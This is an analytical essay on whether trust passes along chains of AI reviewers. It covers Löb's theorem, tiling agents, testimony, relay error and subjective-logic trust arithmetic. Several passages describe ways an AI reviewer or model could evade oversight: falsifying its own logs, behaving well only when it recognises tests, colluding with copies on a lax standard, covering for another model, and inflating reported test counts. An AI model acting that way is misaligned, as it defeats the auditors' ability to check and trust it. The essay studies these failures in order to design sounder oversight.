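Mathematics offers another way for trust to pass without loss. Suppose that the auditors, B and C are formal systems with fixed axioms and rules, and that each accepts a statement only when it has a proof. A trusts B if, for every statement φ, A can prove "if B proves φ, then φ". Suppose that A trusts B in this sense and B trusts C. Then A trusts C:

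1. B proves "if C proves φ, then φ".
2. A can check B's proof line by line, so A proves that B has proved this.
3. A trusts B about every statement, including this one. So A proves that, if B has proved "if C proves φ, then φ", then it is so.
4. From steps 2 and 3, A proves "if C proves φ, then φ".

A has not examined C, but as with complete deference, the argument works because A trusts B about every statement, including those about C. Christianson's attempted proof of transitivity failed because Carol's words meant one thing to Bob and another to Alice. A formal proof avoids that problem if all three systems use the same language.

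### Löb's theorem

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits trust by proof. It applies to standard formal systems that include basic arithmetic and can describe their own proofs. Such a system can prove that its proofs of a statement φ are reliable ("if this system proves φ, then φ") only if it can already prove φ.

Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* has a proof, then φ", and suppose the system proves "if φ has a proof, then φ".

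1. A proof of *S* would yield a proof of φ, because *S* says that φ holds if *S* has a proof, and *S* would then have one. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if *S* has a proof, then φ has a proof".
2. Together with the supposition, this gives "if *S* has a proof, then φ".
3. But that sentence is *S*. So the system has proved *S*, and therefore it can prove φ.

A system that trusted itself about every statement would prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can trust itself about every statement.

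Trust by proof therefore can't run in a circle. If B trusted C and C trusted B, the four steps above would show that B trusted itself, and B would be inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so its approval is worthless. Trust by proof must run from a system with stronger axioms to one with weaker axioms. This doesn't prevent people from overseeing a more capable AI, because C might find proofs in seconds that no person would ever find and still use weaker axioms than its overseers do.

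### Agents that build their successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies Löb's theorem to a chain of AI systems. The paper considers an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. Building a successor is an action, so the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will serve the goal too. It can't check those actions one by one beforehand, since a more capable successor will think of actions that the agent did not. The agent knows only that the successor will also act on proofs, so it needs to prove that anything the successor proves is true.

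An agent might build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof if the successor uses the same axioms and those axioms are consistent. The agent can build a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only one with even weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it, but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

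The obstacle is mild for a short chain of fixed length. Three overseers need three sets of axioms of decreasing strength, and even the weakest can be strong enough for ordinary mathematics. The obstacle is more serious for nested scalable oversight if developers mean to repeat the same step indefinitely.

Loosening the requirement can let an agent put off an important task forever. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naive approaches either allow this or stop the agent from justifying obviously safe changes to itself. For example, an agent that must make sure somebody presses a button could leave the job to its successor, which it trusts to make sure of the same thing. If every successor does the same, nobody ever presses the button. Each overseer in an open-ended chain could leave the hardest test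 to the next in the same way.

### Replacing proof with probability

Another reply is to require high probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that requires only high probability might therefore be able to trust a successor like itself, or its own later judgement.

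*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) has a theorem of this kind about a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Roughly, in the long run, if the reasoner supposes that its later probability for a statement will be above *p*, its present probability is at least about *p*. The theorem assumes that the reasoner's access to its later probabilities is slightly blurred, and the paper calls the version with exact access "false and undesirable". For example, the sentence "the later probability of this sentence is at most 50%" is false if its later probability is above 50%. A sensible reasoner who supposes this therefore gives the sentence a probability of 0, while the exact version would require at least about 50%.

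Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever they expect to be best. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They first prove that an agent that picks its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes no later decisions it would need to trust.

Their more realistic result concerns an agent that decides case by case. It knows how it will decide later, but not what it will choose. The proof needs five assumptions, some of them strong. For instance, a modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

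They also have to assume that the agent can coordinate with itself. To show why, they describe an agent that presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although green twice would be better. Two copies of a reviewer model could similarly settle on a lax standard because each expects the other to apply it.

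Demski and colleagues list people's trust in AI as one application of such theorems, but think they are far from yielding much practical advice. The kind of trust they study also depends on the agent's beliefs. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs could be content with a bad successor, so the result alone wouldn't show that its trust was warranted.

### Which conditions a chain of learned models could meet

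Current AI models learn from data and make false statements, so nobody can prove that everything they conclude is true. But a model can attach a proof to a particular piece of work. Suppose C writes a program, along with a proof that the program never reads a file outside a certain folder. A small, fixed proof checker can confirm this, so the auditors need to trust the checker but not C. They also avoid the Löbian obstacle, because nobody has to prove anything about C's judgement in general. The method works only where someone can state the requirement formally. That is possible for file access, but nobody knows how to formally state what makes research honest.

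Complete deference is also unattainable. It would require B to have consistent probabilities for every statement, and the auditors to be certain how B regards C. The auditors would also need to have no inadmissible evidence, such as signs of tampering by C that B hasn't seen. Gallow, following the philosopher David Lewis, calls evidence admissible if you should keep deferring to the expert after receiving it.

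A chain of learned models could come close to a narrower condition, in which the auditors accept B's opinions about one kind of work and about C's verdicts on that work. The auditors can test for this using many programs whose faults they know. Before B sees C's verdict on a program, they ask B how likely the program is to be sound if C approves it and if C rejects it. They then compare B's answers with how often the approved and rejected programs are sound. If B says 95% for programs that C approves, but only 70% of them are sound, B overrates C and the auditors shouldn't adopt its trust in C.

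The auditors can also compare B's accuracy with their own. Dorst and colleagues prove that letting an expert settle every decision is justified exactly when you expect its estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this from measures that score one quantity at a time to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together. So a good score on one measure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because B could do well on average and still be badly wrong about the few programs that matter most.

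If B's answers closely match the results, the auditors have good reason to rely on B's opinion of C for programs like those tested. But a test of limited size can't give them the certainty that step 3 of the deference argument requires, so the auditors should trust C somewhat less than B does.

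## Ask whether reasons or only verdicts are passed along

B can send the auditors only its verdict that C is approved, or it can also send its reasons, such as the faults it looked for and its test results. Often they get only the verdict, because the full record is too long or too technical for them, or because B's owner keeps it private. Philosophers study what people can learn from a verdict alone as part of their work on testimony, a term they use for anything one party tells another.

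### Reasons to believe that someone else has reasons

We all believe many things that we have no evidence for ourselves. Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own in *Epistemic Dependence*, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He argues that such beliefs are rational if we have good reasons to think somebody else has the evidence, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose team examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many authors of such a paper don't know how their co-authors reached a given number in it.

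Hardwig stated the idea as a principle in 1991, which Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, quotes and discusses. Write G_A(*p*) for "A has good reasons to believe *p*", where *p* is any statement. The principle is then

if G_A(G_B(*p*)), then G_A(*p*).

For example, if the auditors have good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to think C is sound, they also have good reasons to think C is sound.

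Hardwig calls this an odd kind of reason because it isn't evidence for *p*. B's test results are the evidence that C is sound, and learning that B has them adds nothing to that evidence. If B approves C and another reviewer rejects it, auditors who see only the verdicts can't weigh one set of results against the other. Unless they know which reviewer is better, Hardwig would have them suspend judgement or admit that their choice has no rational basis.

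A chain of such reasons also has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If B approved C because a second reviewer had, and that reviewer was relying on B, nobody has tested C.

### Applying the principle twice

Suppose C writes a program, tests it and reports that it is sound. Let *p* be "the program is sound". B has good reasons to believe that C has good reasons for *p*, and the auditors have good reasons to believe this about B. In symbols, we start from G_A(G_B(G_C(*p*))) and apply the principle twice:

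1. Treat "C has good reasons for *p*" as the statement that B has reasons to believe. The principle gives G_A(G_C(*p*)).
2. Apply the principle again, this time to *p* itself. It gives G_A(*p*).

More applications would cover a longer chain. Hardwig describes a three-party case in which he asks his doctor about the local cardiologists. He adds that checking one expert through another still leaves him relying on experts.

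Hardwig's principle starts from a stronger premise than the three-line argument at the beginning. The premises of that argument are that the auditors have good reasons to trust B, and that B has good reasons to trust C. Hardwig's principle requires the auditors to have good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to trust C. If B has tested C thoroughly but the auditors haven't heard about it, both premises of the three-line argument are true and the auditors still have no reason to trust C. The auditors learn from B's verdict that B has reached a conclusion, but they also need evidence that B is good at reaching conclusions of this kind.

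Even with the right starting point, either step can fail if the auditors know something that B doesn't. Suppose they secretly planted a fault in the program, and both C's tests and B's checks happened to miss it. C has good reasons to believe that the program is sound, and the auditors know this. But because they also know about the fault, they have no good reason to believe *p*. The principle therefore needs the extra condition that A has no such evidence against *p*.

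Good reasons can also become too weak as they pass along the chain. Suppose reasons count as good when they make a statement at least 90% likely, and the auditors are 90% sure that C has good reasons for *p*. If C does, they think the program is 90% likely to be sound. If C doesn't, they think it is 50% likely. Their overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which is below 90%.

Hardwig has a parallel principle for knowledge, which says that if A knows that B knows *p*, then A knows *p*. Kappel points out that it follows from the widely accepted ideas that whatever anyone knows is true and that people know what they competently deduce from what they know. Planted faults don't count against this version, because nobody can know that a faulty program is sound. But its premise is much harder to establish. B can't know that C is sound unless C is sound, so the auditors can't know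 that B knows it while they still have serious doubts about C.

### What the auditors need to know about B

In a summary that Kappel quotes, Hardwig lists what a hearer has to accept before relying on a speaker. Applied to the reviewer, the auditors need to accept that:

1. B really did issue the verdict.
2. B reported truthfully what it had concluded.
3. B was in a position to know what good evidence would be, and to have it.
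4. B actually has good evidence when it takes itself to have it.

A digital signature can settle the first point. The auditors' figures for B's miss rate bear mainly on the fourth, and only for the kind of work they tested. The third can fail even for an excellent reviewer. If the auditors tested B on whole programs, but C's developer gives it only a summary of what C did, B may be unable to find the faults it would normally find.

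Kappel objects that someone who has good reasons to accept all four points no longer needs trust. In large research projects, people often lack such reasons and rely on their colleagues anyway. He describes their trust as a disposition to believe a source without inferring its reliability from evidence. In his view, this disposition can give them knowledge if it discriminates between good and bad sources and responds to warning signs. This may describe how research teams work, but it doesn't help auditors who have to justify their reliance on B to somebody else. Warranted trust, as defined earlier, requires evidence they can point to.

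Evidence about B's motives matters more when the auditors can't judge its reasoning. Hardwig notes that an expert's bias matters less to other experts, who can test the expert's arguments. An outsider can't do that, so has to ask whether the expert is honest and disinterested. If auditors learn that B tends to favour models from its own developer, they should worry much more when they have only B's verdict than when they can inspect its tests.

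### Whether a verdict carries B's warrant with it

On a more generous view, telling someone something can pass on the speaker's warrant for believing it. Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, begins with Descartes's remark that when we reach the last step of a long proof, we no longer have all the earlier steps in view and only remember having checked them. Memory preserves the justification we had without adding any. According to Burge, communication can do the same between people.

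He also argues that a hearer doesn't first need evidence that the speaker is reliable. In his view, we are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true unless we have a reason to doubt it, because intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source and reason is a guide to truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes the objection that this argument seems to assume the speaker's rational faculties are working properly. The objection is especially serious for AI reviewers, because a language model can write an equally clear report whether its conclusion is right or wrong.

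On a simple version of the view that testimony only preserves warrant, a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel discuss a well-known counterexample from Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008). Stella, a teacher, believes in creationism as a matter of faith, although she accepts that the scientific evidence is against it. She thinks her duty is to teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils believe her and seem to gain knowledge.

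Robert Audi replies that the pupils may not know it, since they are relying on someone who would teach whatever the school required. If they also have reason to think the school requires only true things, they may know it, but not from testimony alone. Paul Faulkner answers that the simple version was badly stated. He says the pupils' knowledge comes from the scientists whose work Stella read, and it is enough that somebody earlier in the chain knew.

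Carter and Nickel construct a case to answer both replies. Three religious physicists each set up a laboratory, expecting to show that a certain particle can't be observed. One observes it and submits a paper, and the other two referee it after repeating the experiment successfully. Because of their faith, none of them believes the result. Stella then chooses to teach it in an optional physics class. Nobody in the chain believes the particle exists, yet the pupils seem to learn that it does. Carter and Nickel report that examples like these later led Burge to retreat from the requirement that somebody in the chain must know.

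Lackey thinks the pupils learn because Stella's words are reliable, whatever she believes. Her account suits AI reviewers because the auditors don't have to settle whether a model has beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which a customer gets a call from a computer-generated voice about suspicious activity on a credit card. The customer seems to learn from the call even if the computer knows nothing.

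### When the verdict is right but the grounds are bad

Stella has good evidence for what she says and merely doesn't believe it. In another of Lackey's examples, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman mistakes zebras for elephants but also has a pathological urge to say "zebra" whenever she thinks she sees an elephant. Her two faults cancel out, so her reports of zebras are correct. It is much less clear that anyone could gain knowledge by relying on her than by relying on Stella.

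An AI reviewer might be like either woman. One reviewer might apply a sound written standard that it would not have chosen on its own. That is acceptable if it applies the standard consistently, though Audi's worry then shifts to who wrote the standard and who can change it. Another reviewer might give the right answers for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose B approves every program with thorough comments and rejects the rest. If the sound programs in the auditors' test happened to have thorough comments and the faulty ones didn't, B's miss rate would be very low.

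On the view that testimony transmits warrant, B had no warrant for its verdicts and so had none to pass on. On Lackey's view, the auditors could still learn from B's verdicts on programs like those in the test, because B's verdicts on such programs were reliable. On either view, if C comments all its work thoroughly, whether or not the work is sound, B will approve all of it, and B's approval will be no evidence that the work is sound.

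By the definition used here, the auditors' trust in B was warranted for programs like those they tested, because their evidence supported it. But they can't tell which other programs are similar enough without knowing what B responds to. They can investigate this without seeing B's reasoning, by removing the comments from some sound programs and adding thorough comments to some faulty ones. If B's verdicts depend on the comments, the earlier miss rate is weak evidence of how B will do with C.

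### What happens to a claim over a long relay

So far, the auditors have received the verdict exactly as B gave it. In a relay chain, where each party repeats the previous party's claim, the claim may change along the way. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke argued that testimony gets weaker at each remove from the original fact. A credible witness gives good proof, an equally credible person who only repeats the witness gives weaker proof, and a third person who repeats the second gives weaker proof still. Locke cited the English legal rule that courts would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of a copy.

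An anonymous 1699 paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, which historians usually attribute to the English churchman George Hooper, expressed this idea mathematically. Its rule is to multiply the credibilities of successive reporters. If each has a credibility of 0.9, a report's credibility is 0.9³, or 72.9%, after three reporters and 34.9% after ten.

David Hume objected that this kind of reasoning implied that all evidence for ancient history must eventually disappear. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that people would still believe Julius Caesar existed, even after a thousand ages, as long as learning and printing continued as they were. Many steps connect the original fact to the modern book, but he wrote that we know them all once we know one, because they all depend on the fidelity of copyists and printers.

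We can test these views with a simple model. Suppose that a claim is either "sound" or "unsound", that the first party has it right, and that each relay reports what it heard with probability *q* and otherwise reverses it. Let *a*ₙ be the probability that the claim is correct after *n* relays. It is correct after the next relay if it was correct and the relay kept it, or if it was wrong and the relay reversed it:

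*a*ₙ₊₁ = *q* × *a*ₙ + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*ₙ).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives *a*ₙ₊₁ − ½ = (2*q* − 1)(*a*ₙ − ½). Each relay therefore multiplies the claim's advantage over a coin toss by 2*q* − 1. Since *a*₀ = 1, it follows that

*a*ₙ = (1 + (2*q* − 1)ⁿ)/2.

With *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Relays | Chance that no relay reversed the claim | Chance that the claim arrives correct |
|---|---|---|
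| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 55.4% |

The middle column follows the 1699 rule. The values in the last column are higher because two reversals restore the original claim. After ten relays, the claim is still correct slightly more often than not, but a listener learns very little from it.

In the model, a claim becomes less likely to be correct with each relay, as Locke held, but how quickly depends heavily on *q*. If *q* is 0.9999, the claim is still 99% likely to be correct after a hundred relays, and about 91% likely after a thousand. Hume's copyists were far better than our relays with *q* = 0.9. He may also have had a different kind of doubt in mind. If we are 95% sure that printing preserves texts almost perfectly, a second printing doesn't lower that figure to 0.95 × 0.95, because the same doubt about the method applies to both printings. Hume was right that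 such a doubt doesn't multiply with the number of steps, though separate copying errors do add up.

The formula also assumes that the relays err independently, are equally accurate, and are as likely to reverse a true claim as a false one, and that none of them checks the claim or adds anything to it. Real messages may change in ways other than reversal. In *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2006) describe reputation as a rumour that each party may modify, so that one source can give rise to several reputations along different routes. With more than two possible messages, a second error will often produce another wrong message instead of restoring the right one.

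Certification chains need a different calculation because each link is a different claim. If the auditors are wrong about B, a mistake by B doesn't cancel theirs. C may still be sound, but that depends on the base rate and B's miss rate, which the formula omits. The formula does apply when other systems forward B's verdict to the auditors. A signature that every recipient can check brings *q* very close to 1 for that part of the chain, but it doesn't make B's verdict right.

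### When B's approval takes C's soundness for granted

B can draw a valid conclusion from good evidence and pass it on accurately, yet give the auditors no new reason to believe the thing they most want to know. *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), Luca Moretti and Tommaso Piazza's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how. In an example from Crispin Wright, Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and deduce that she isn't Jocelyn. The deduction is valid, but it can't give you a reason to think she isn't Jocelyn, because the girl's looks support "this is Jessica" only if you already have some other reason to rule out Jocelyn.

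In general, suppose that evidence *e* supports a statement *p*, and that you know another statement *q* follows from *p* (*q* here is not the accuracy of a relay). Your justification for *p* transmits to *q* if at least part of your justification for *q* comes from *e* supporting *p* and your knowing that *q* follows. It fails to transmit if *e* supports *p* only when you already have independent justification for *q*. You may still be justified in believing both statements, but the argument from *p* to *q* adds nothing to your justification for *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same argument can transmit justification if the evidence is different. If the girl's passport identifies her as Jessica, it gives you a reason to believe that she is Jessica, and this reason transmits to the conclusion that she isn't Jocelyn.

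The same thing can happen when B reviews C from a log that C wrote itself:

- *e*: C's log shows that its program passed every test.
- *p*: The program passed every test, and C's log is a genuine record of this.
- *q*: C didn't falsify its log.

If *p* is true, *q* must be true. But the log supports *p* only if B already has reason to think that C doesn't falsify logs. If the auditors conclude from B's approval that C is honest, they treat an assumption of B's review as one of its findings. A log from a separate system that C can't alter would serve the same purpose as the passport.

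A numerical example shows how misleading the argument can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that C falsifies its logs so that they always look clean, and that an honest C would produce a clean log 70% of the time. Before B sees the log, the probability of *p* is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. A clean log raises this to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.1), or about 86%. But it also lowers the chance that C is honest from 90% to the same 86%, because a dishonest C is more likely than an honest one to produce a clean log.

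In another of the encyclopedia's examples, you see animals in a zoo pen that look like zebras, so you conclude that they are zebras, and therefore that they aren't mules in disguise. Their looks can't rule out a good disguise. But an ordinary visitor has other evidence, since disguising mules would take the zoo time and money, bring it no comparable benefit and be fairly easy to expose. Similarly, C's good behaviour throughout B's tests can't rule out that C behaves well only because it recognises them. The auditors need other evidence, for example that C can't tell B's tests from ordinary use, and they may be much less sure of that than a visitor is about the zoo.

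Philosophers still disagree about some details. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright and the article's two authors have described cases with this structure in which the argument seems to strengthen a person's existing justification. Even in these cases, the person must start with some independent justification for the conclusion, so an auditor who has none can't get it from B's approval.

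### When a source vouches for its own record

A related mistake can make an overseer look reliable when nobody has checked it. Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and therefore that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

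Vogel used the case to argue against theories on which a reliable source gives people knowledge even if they have no reason to think it reliable. If Roxanne's gauge works, these theories seem to let her know each fact in its record, and so learn far too easily that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets a source give us knowledge before we know it is reliable.

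The reviewer's record can come about in the same way. Suppose B approves fifty models, then monitors them for the developer and reports that all fifty behaved well. The auditors count fifty correct approvals and become more confident in B, so they accept its approval of C with fewer questions. But this method would also give a perfect record to a reviewer that approved everything and never reported a problem. If B can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage during a review, it may well miss it during monitoring too.

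Adding overseers doesn't help if they all vouch for one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the problem with using testimony alone to confirm that people generally tell the truth. Bill can confirm what Alice said, and Carly can confirm that Bill is reliable, but somebody has to confirm that Carly is. The checks either go in a circle or continue without end. Similarly, if B approves C and C later audits B, each can have an excellent record based on the other's word.

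Some self-checks are still worth making. If B reviews the same program twice and gives different verdicts, at least one is wrong, so repeated reviews can expose random errors, though not mistakes that B makes every time. To find those, the auditors need results that would come out differently if B were unreliable. They could have people investigate a random sample of the fifty models in depth, or count the failures that users report without B's help.

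## Calculate how much trust remains after each link

Auditors who have tested B and know how B tested C may want to combine the two sets of results into one figure for C. Computer scientists have built models that do this, mainly for online markets and file-sharing networks, where people can often rely only on other users' reports. The arithmetic is easy, but every model includes an assumption about how an unreliable recommender behaves, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption.

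### From a track record to an opinion

The best-known of these models is subjective logic, which Jøsang began to develop in the 1990s. It describes trust as an opinion with four parts. For the statement "C does its work properly", they are:

- belief *b*, the weight of the evidence for the statement
- disbelief *d*, the weight of the evidence against it
- uncertainty *u*, the weight that the evidence leaves unassigned
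- the base rate *a*, the probability of the statement before any evidence.

The first three add up to 1. The base rate then turns an opinion into a single number, the expected trust:

E = *b* + *a* × *u*.

An opinion can come from a simple count. If someone has seen *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, then

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

If B gave the right verdict on 9 programs out of 10, the auditors' belief in B is 0.75, their disbelief is 0.08 and their uncertainty is 0.17. If B was right on 900 out of 1,000, the share of right verdicts is the same but uncertainty falls to 0.002. With a base rate of 0.5, expected trust is 0.83 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

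The number 2 in these formulas is partly a choice. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) shows that any positive constant would satisfy the basic requirements, such as full uncertainty when there is no evidence. With a larger constant, the auditors need more evidence to outweigh their uncertainty.

### Discounting B's opinion

Let the auditors' opinion of B as a judge be (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁), and B's opinion of C be (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂). Discounting reduces the weight of B's opinion according to the auditors' trust in B:

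- *b* = *b*₁ × *b*₂
- *d* = *b*₁ × *d*₂
- *u* = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁ × *u*₂.

The base rate for C does not change. This rule is still standard, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives it in the same form. As explained earlier, the auditors' trust in B must be referral trust.

Under this rule, distrust of B becomes uncertainty about C. If the auditors think B is a hopeless judge, B's approval gives them no reason to trust or distrust C.

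Now take a chain in which every link has the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1), which corresponds to 18 good outcomes and no bad ones. Belief after *n* links is 0.9ⁿ and everything else is uncertainty, so

Eₙ = 0.9ⁿ + *a* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Links | Belief | Expected trust, base rate 0.5 | Expected trust, base rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.865 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.674 | 0.414 |
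| 30 | 0.042 | 0.521 | 0.138 |

After ten links, an expected trust of 0.674 may sound moderately reassuring, but almost half of it comes from the base rate. If only one system in ten is sound to begin with, the same chain gives 0.414. As the chain gets longer, expected trust returns to whatever the auditors assumed before anyone checked anything. A score from a long chain therefore means little unless its author also states the base rate and says where it came from. (With a base rate of 0.5, the figures match those of the relay formula in the previous section for *q* = 0.95.)

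### Several routes to the same system

Auditors may hear about C from more than one reviewer. Subjective logic combines independent opinions by adding up the good and bad outcomes behind them, an operation called fusion. For two opinions with no disbelief, the fused belief is

*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁)/(*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂).

In 2006, Jøsang, Hayward and Pope published an example that uses both discounting and fusion. The following chain adapts it to our auditors and gives the same results. The auditors have a belief of 0.9 in B and 0.3 in a second reviewer. Both reviewers have a belief of 0.9 in a specialist, who has a belief of 0.9 in C. The rest of each opinion is uncertainty.

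1. The route through B gives the auditors a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the specialist.
2. The route through the second reviewer gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
3. Fusing the two gives a belief of 0.82 in the specialist.
4. Discounting the specialist's opinion of C gives 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.74.

Suppose the auditors then discover that B has made serious mistakes, and their belief in B drops to 0.1. Their belief in C falls to 0.287. With a base rate of 0.5, expected trust in C falls from 0.87 to 0.64.

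Disbelief in C stays at zero throughout, which is sensible if B was merely careless. If B had been covering for C, its approval should count against C, but discounting never produces that suspicion, so the auditors would have to enter it as separate evidence.

### Counting one link many times

Fusion is only correct for independent evidence. Suppose B vouches for ten specialists, all ten approve C, and every link again has a belief of 0.9. All ten routes to C depend on the auditors' trust in B. If the auditors calculate each route separately, they get ten beliefs of 0.729, which fuse to 0.964, but this counts the evidence for trusting B ten times. If B first fuses what it learns from the specialists, and the auditors then discount the result once, their belief in C is 0.879. Adding more specialists pushes the first figure towards 1, while the second can never exceed 0.9, the auditors' belief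 in B.

The mistake can happen even with a single recommender. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday. Alice's uncertainty from the same two tests is 0.345 if she discounts each day's opinion and then fuses the two, but 0.449 if Bob fuses them first and she discounts the result.

The usual remedy is to rearrange the calculation so that each link appears only once. Škorić and colleagues point out that many networks, including those with loops, can't be rearranged this way without deleting links and losing the information in them. As a precaution, Jøsang recommends that parties pass on only what they learned first-hand. A reviewer would then report its own test results separately from anything it heard from other reviewers.

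Two routes can also share evidence without sharing a link. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, uses different fusion methods for correlated and independent sources. Somebody still has to find out which sources are correlated, and AI reviewers may well miss the same faults, as a later section explains.

### Whether to discount opinions or evidence

Škorić and colleagues think these problems come from a mismatch between fusion, which adds evidence, and discounting, which multiplies opinions. Suppose the auditors' trust in B rests on 18 good outcomes and no bad ones, and C passes every test B gives it. However many tests that is, the discounted opinion is never worth more than 18 good outcomes to the auditors. Škorić and colleagues find it counterintuitive that so much of B's evidence disappears.

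The replacement rule keeps a fixed fraction of B's evidence. The fraction depends on the auditors' trust in B and can equal their belief. With a belief of 0.9, the auditors would count 1,000 good outcomes reported by B as 900. They get the same result whether they fuse evidence before or after discounting it, so they can use a shared link repeatedly without double counting. The method also works with loops.

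The choice of rule makes a large difference. Škorić and colleagues tested both rules on a network of seven users, where only the last had direct evidence about the target, from 10 good outcomes and 90 bad ones. The first user's uncertainty about the target was 0.863 under the old rule, with one link removed to avoid double counting, and 0.046 under the new rule. They acknowledge that such experiments can't prove which method is right, because nobody knows the correct answer.

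The new rule also has a weakness, which we can see in their figures. The first user has a belief of only 0.57 in the second, and the second has a belief of only 0.59 in the third. But the next few links rest on 500 good outcomes each, and by our calculation the first user ends up with a belief of 0.998 in the sixth. The rule keeps only about half of 500 good outcomes, but that is still enough for near certainty, so the doubts at the start of the chain almost vanish.

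This would be dangerous in AI oversight, since a reviewer could offset the auditors' distrust by claiming more tests. If the auditors' belief in B were 0.1 and B reported a million passed tests, they would count 100,000 of them and become practically certain that C was sound. Škorić and colleagues themselves warn that an indirect opinion close to full belief can overwhelm direct evidence.

*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) proposes other discounting rules, under which belief in the target can't exceed belief in the source. Škorić and colleagues reply that such a limit has no basis in the theory of evidence. I think the better rule depends on what the auditors doubt about B. If B runs good tests but loses some of the records at random, it makes sense to keep a fraction of the evidence. If B's tests may be worthless or invented, the auditors need a limit, because more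 of those tests shouldn't increase their trust in the target.

### What an unreliable recommender reports

Muller and Schweitzer explicitly model this kind of doubt in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*. They assume that a recommender either reports its true experience of the target or makes up a report. The listener uses the recommender's past behaviour to estimate how likely the report is to be true, but also needs to know what made-up reports look like.

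Suppose the auditors have seen 18 good outcomes from B and no bad ones, and B reports that C passed 18 tests out of 18. Before seeing this report, they give B a 19/20, or 95%, chance of telling the truth. If made-up reports are random, so that B is equally likely to invent any number of passes from 0 to 18, the chance remains 95%. A true report would make C's expected reliability 0.95, and a made-up one would leave it at 0.5. Overall it is

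0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.93.

Subjective logic gives 0.905 for the same case, because it weights B's report by the belief of 0.9 instead of the 95% chance that it is true.

Now suppose that B always reports a perfect record when it makes something up. The model treats every level of reliability as equally likely for C beforehand, so a truthful B would report 18 passes out of 18 only one time in 19. The chance of a truthful perfect report was therefore 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.05, and the chance of an invented one was also 0.05. Having received a perfect report, the auditors should think it equally likely to be true or invented. C's expected reliability is then

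0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725.

The track records are identical in both cases, and only the assumption about B's false reports differs. Muller and Schweitzer prove that nobody can calculate trust through a recommender without an assumption of this kind, and they urge designers of trust models to state theirs.

They also show that subjective logic can't represent the result correctly. Each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown success rate. Trust through a recommender is instead a mixture of curves, one for the case where the report is true and others for the cases where it isn't. The mixture reduces to a single beta curve only if the recommender always tells the truth or always lies.

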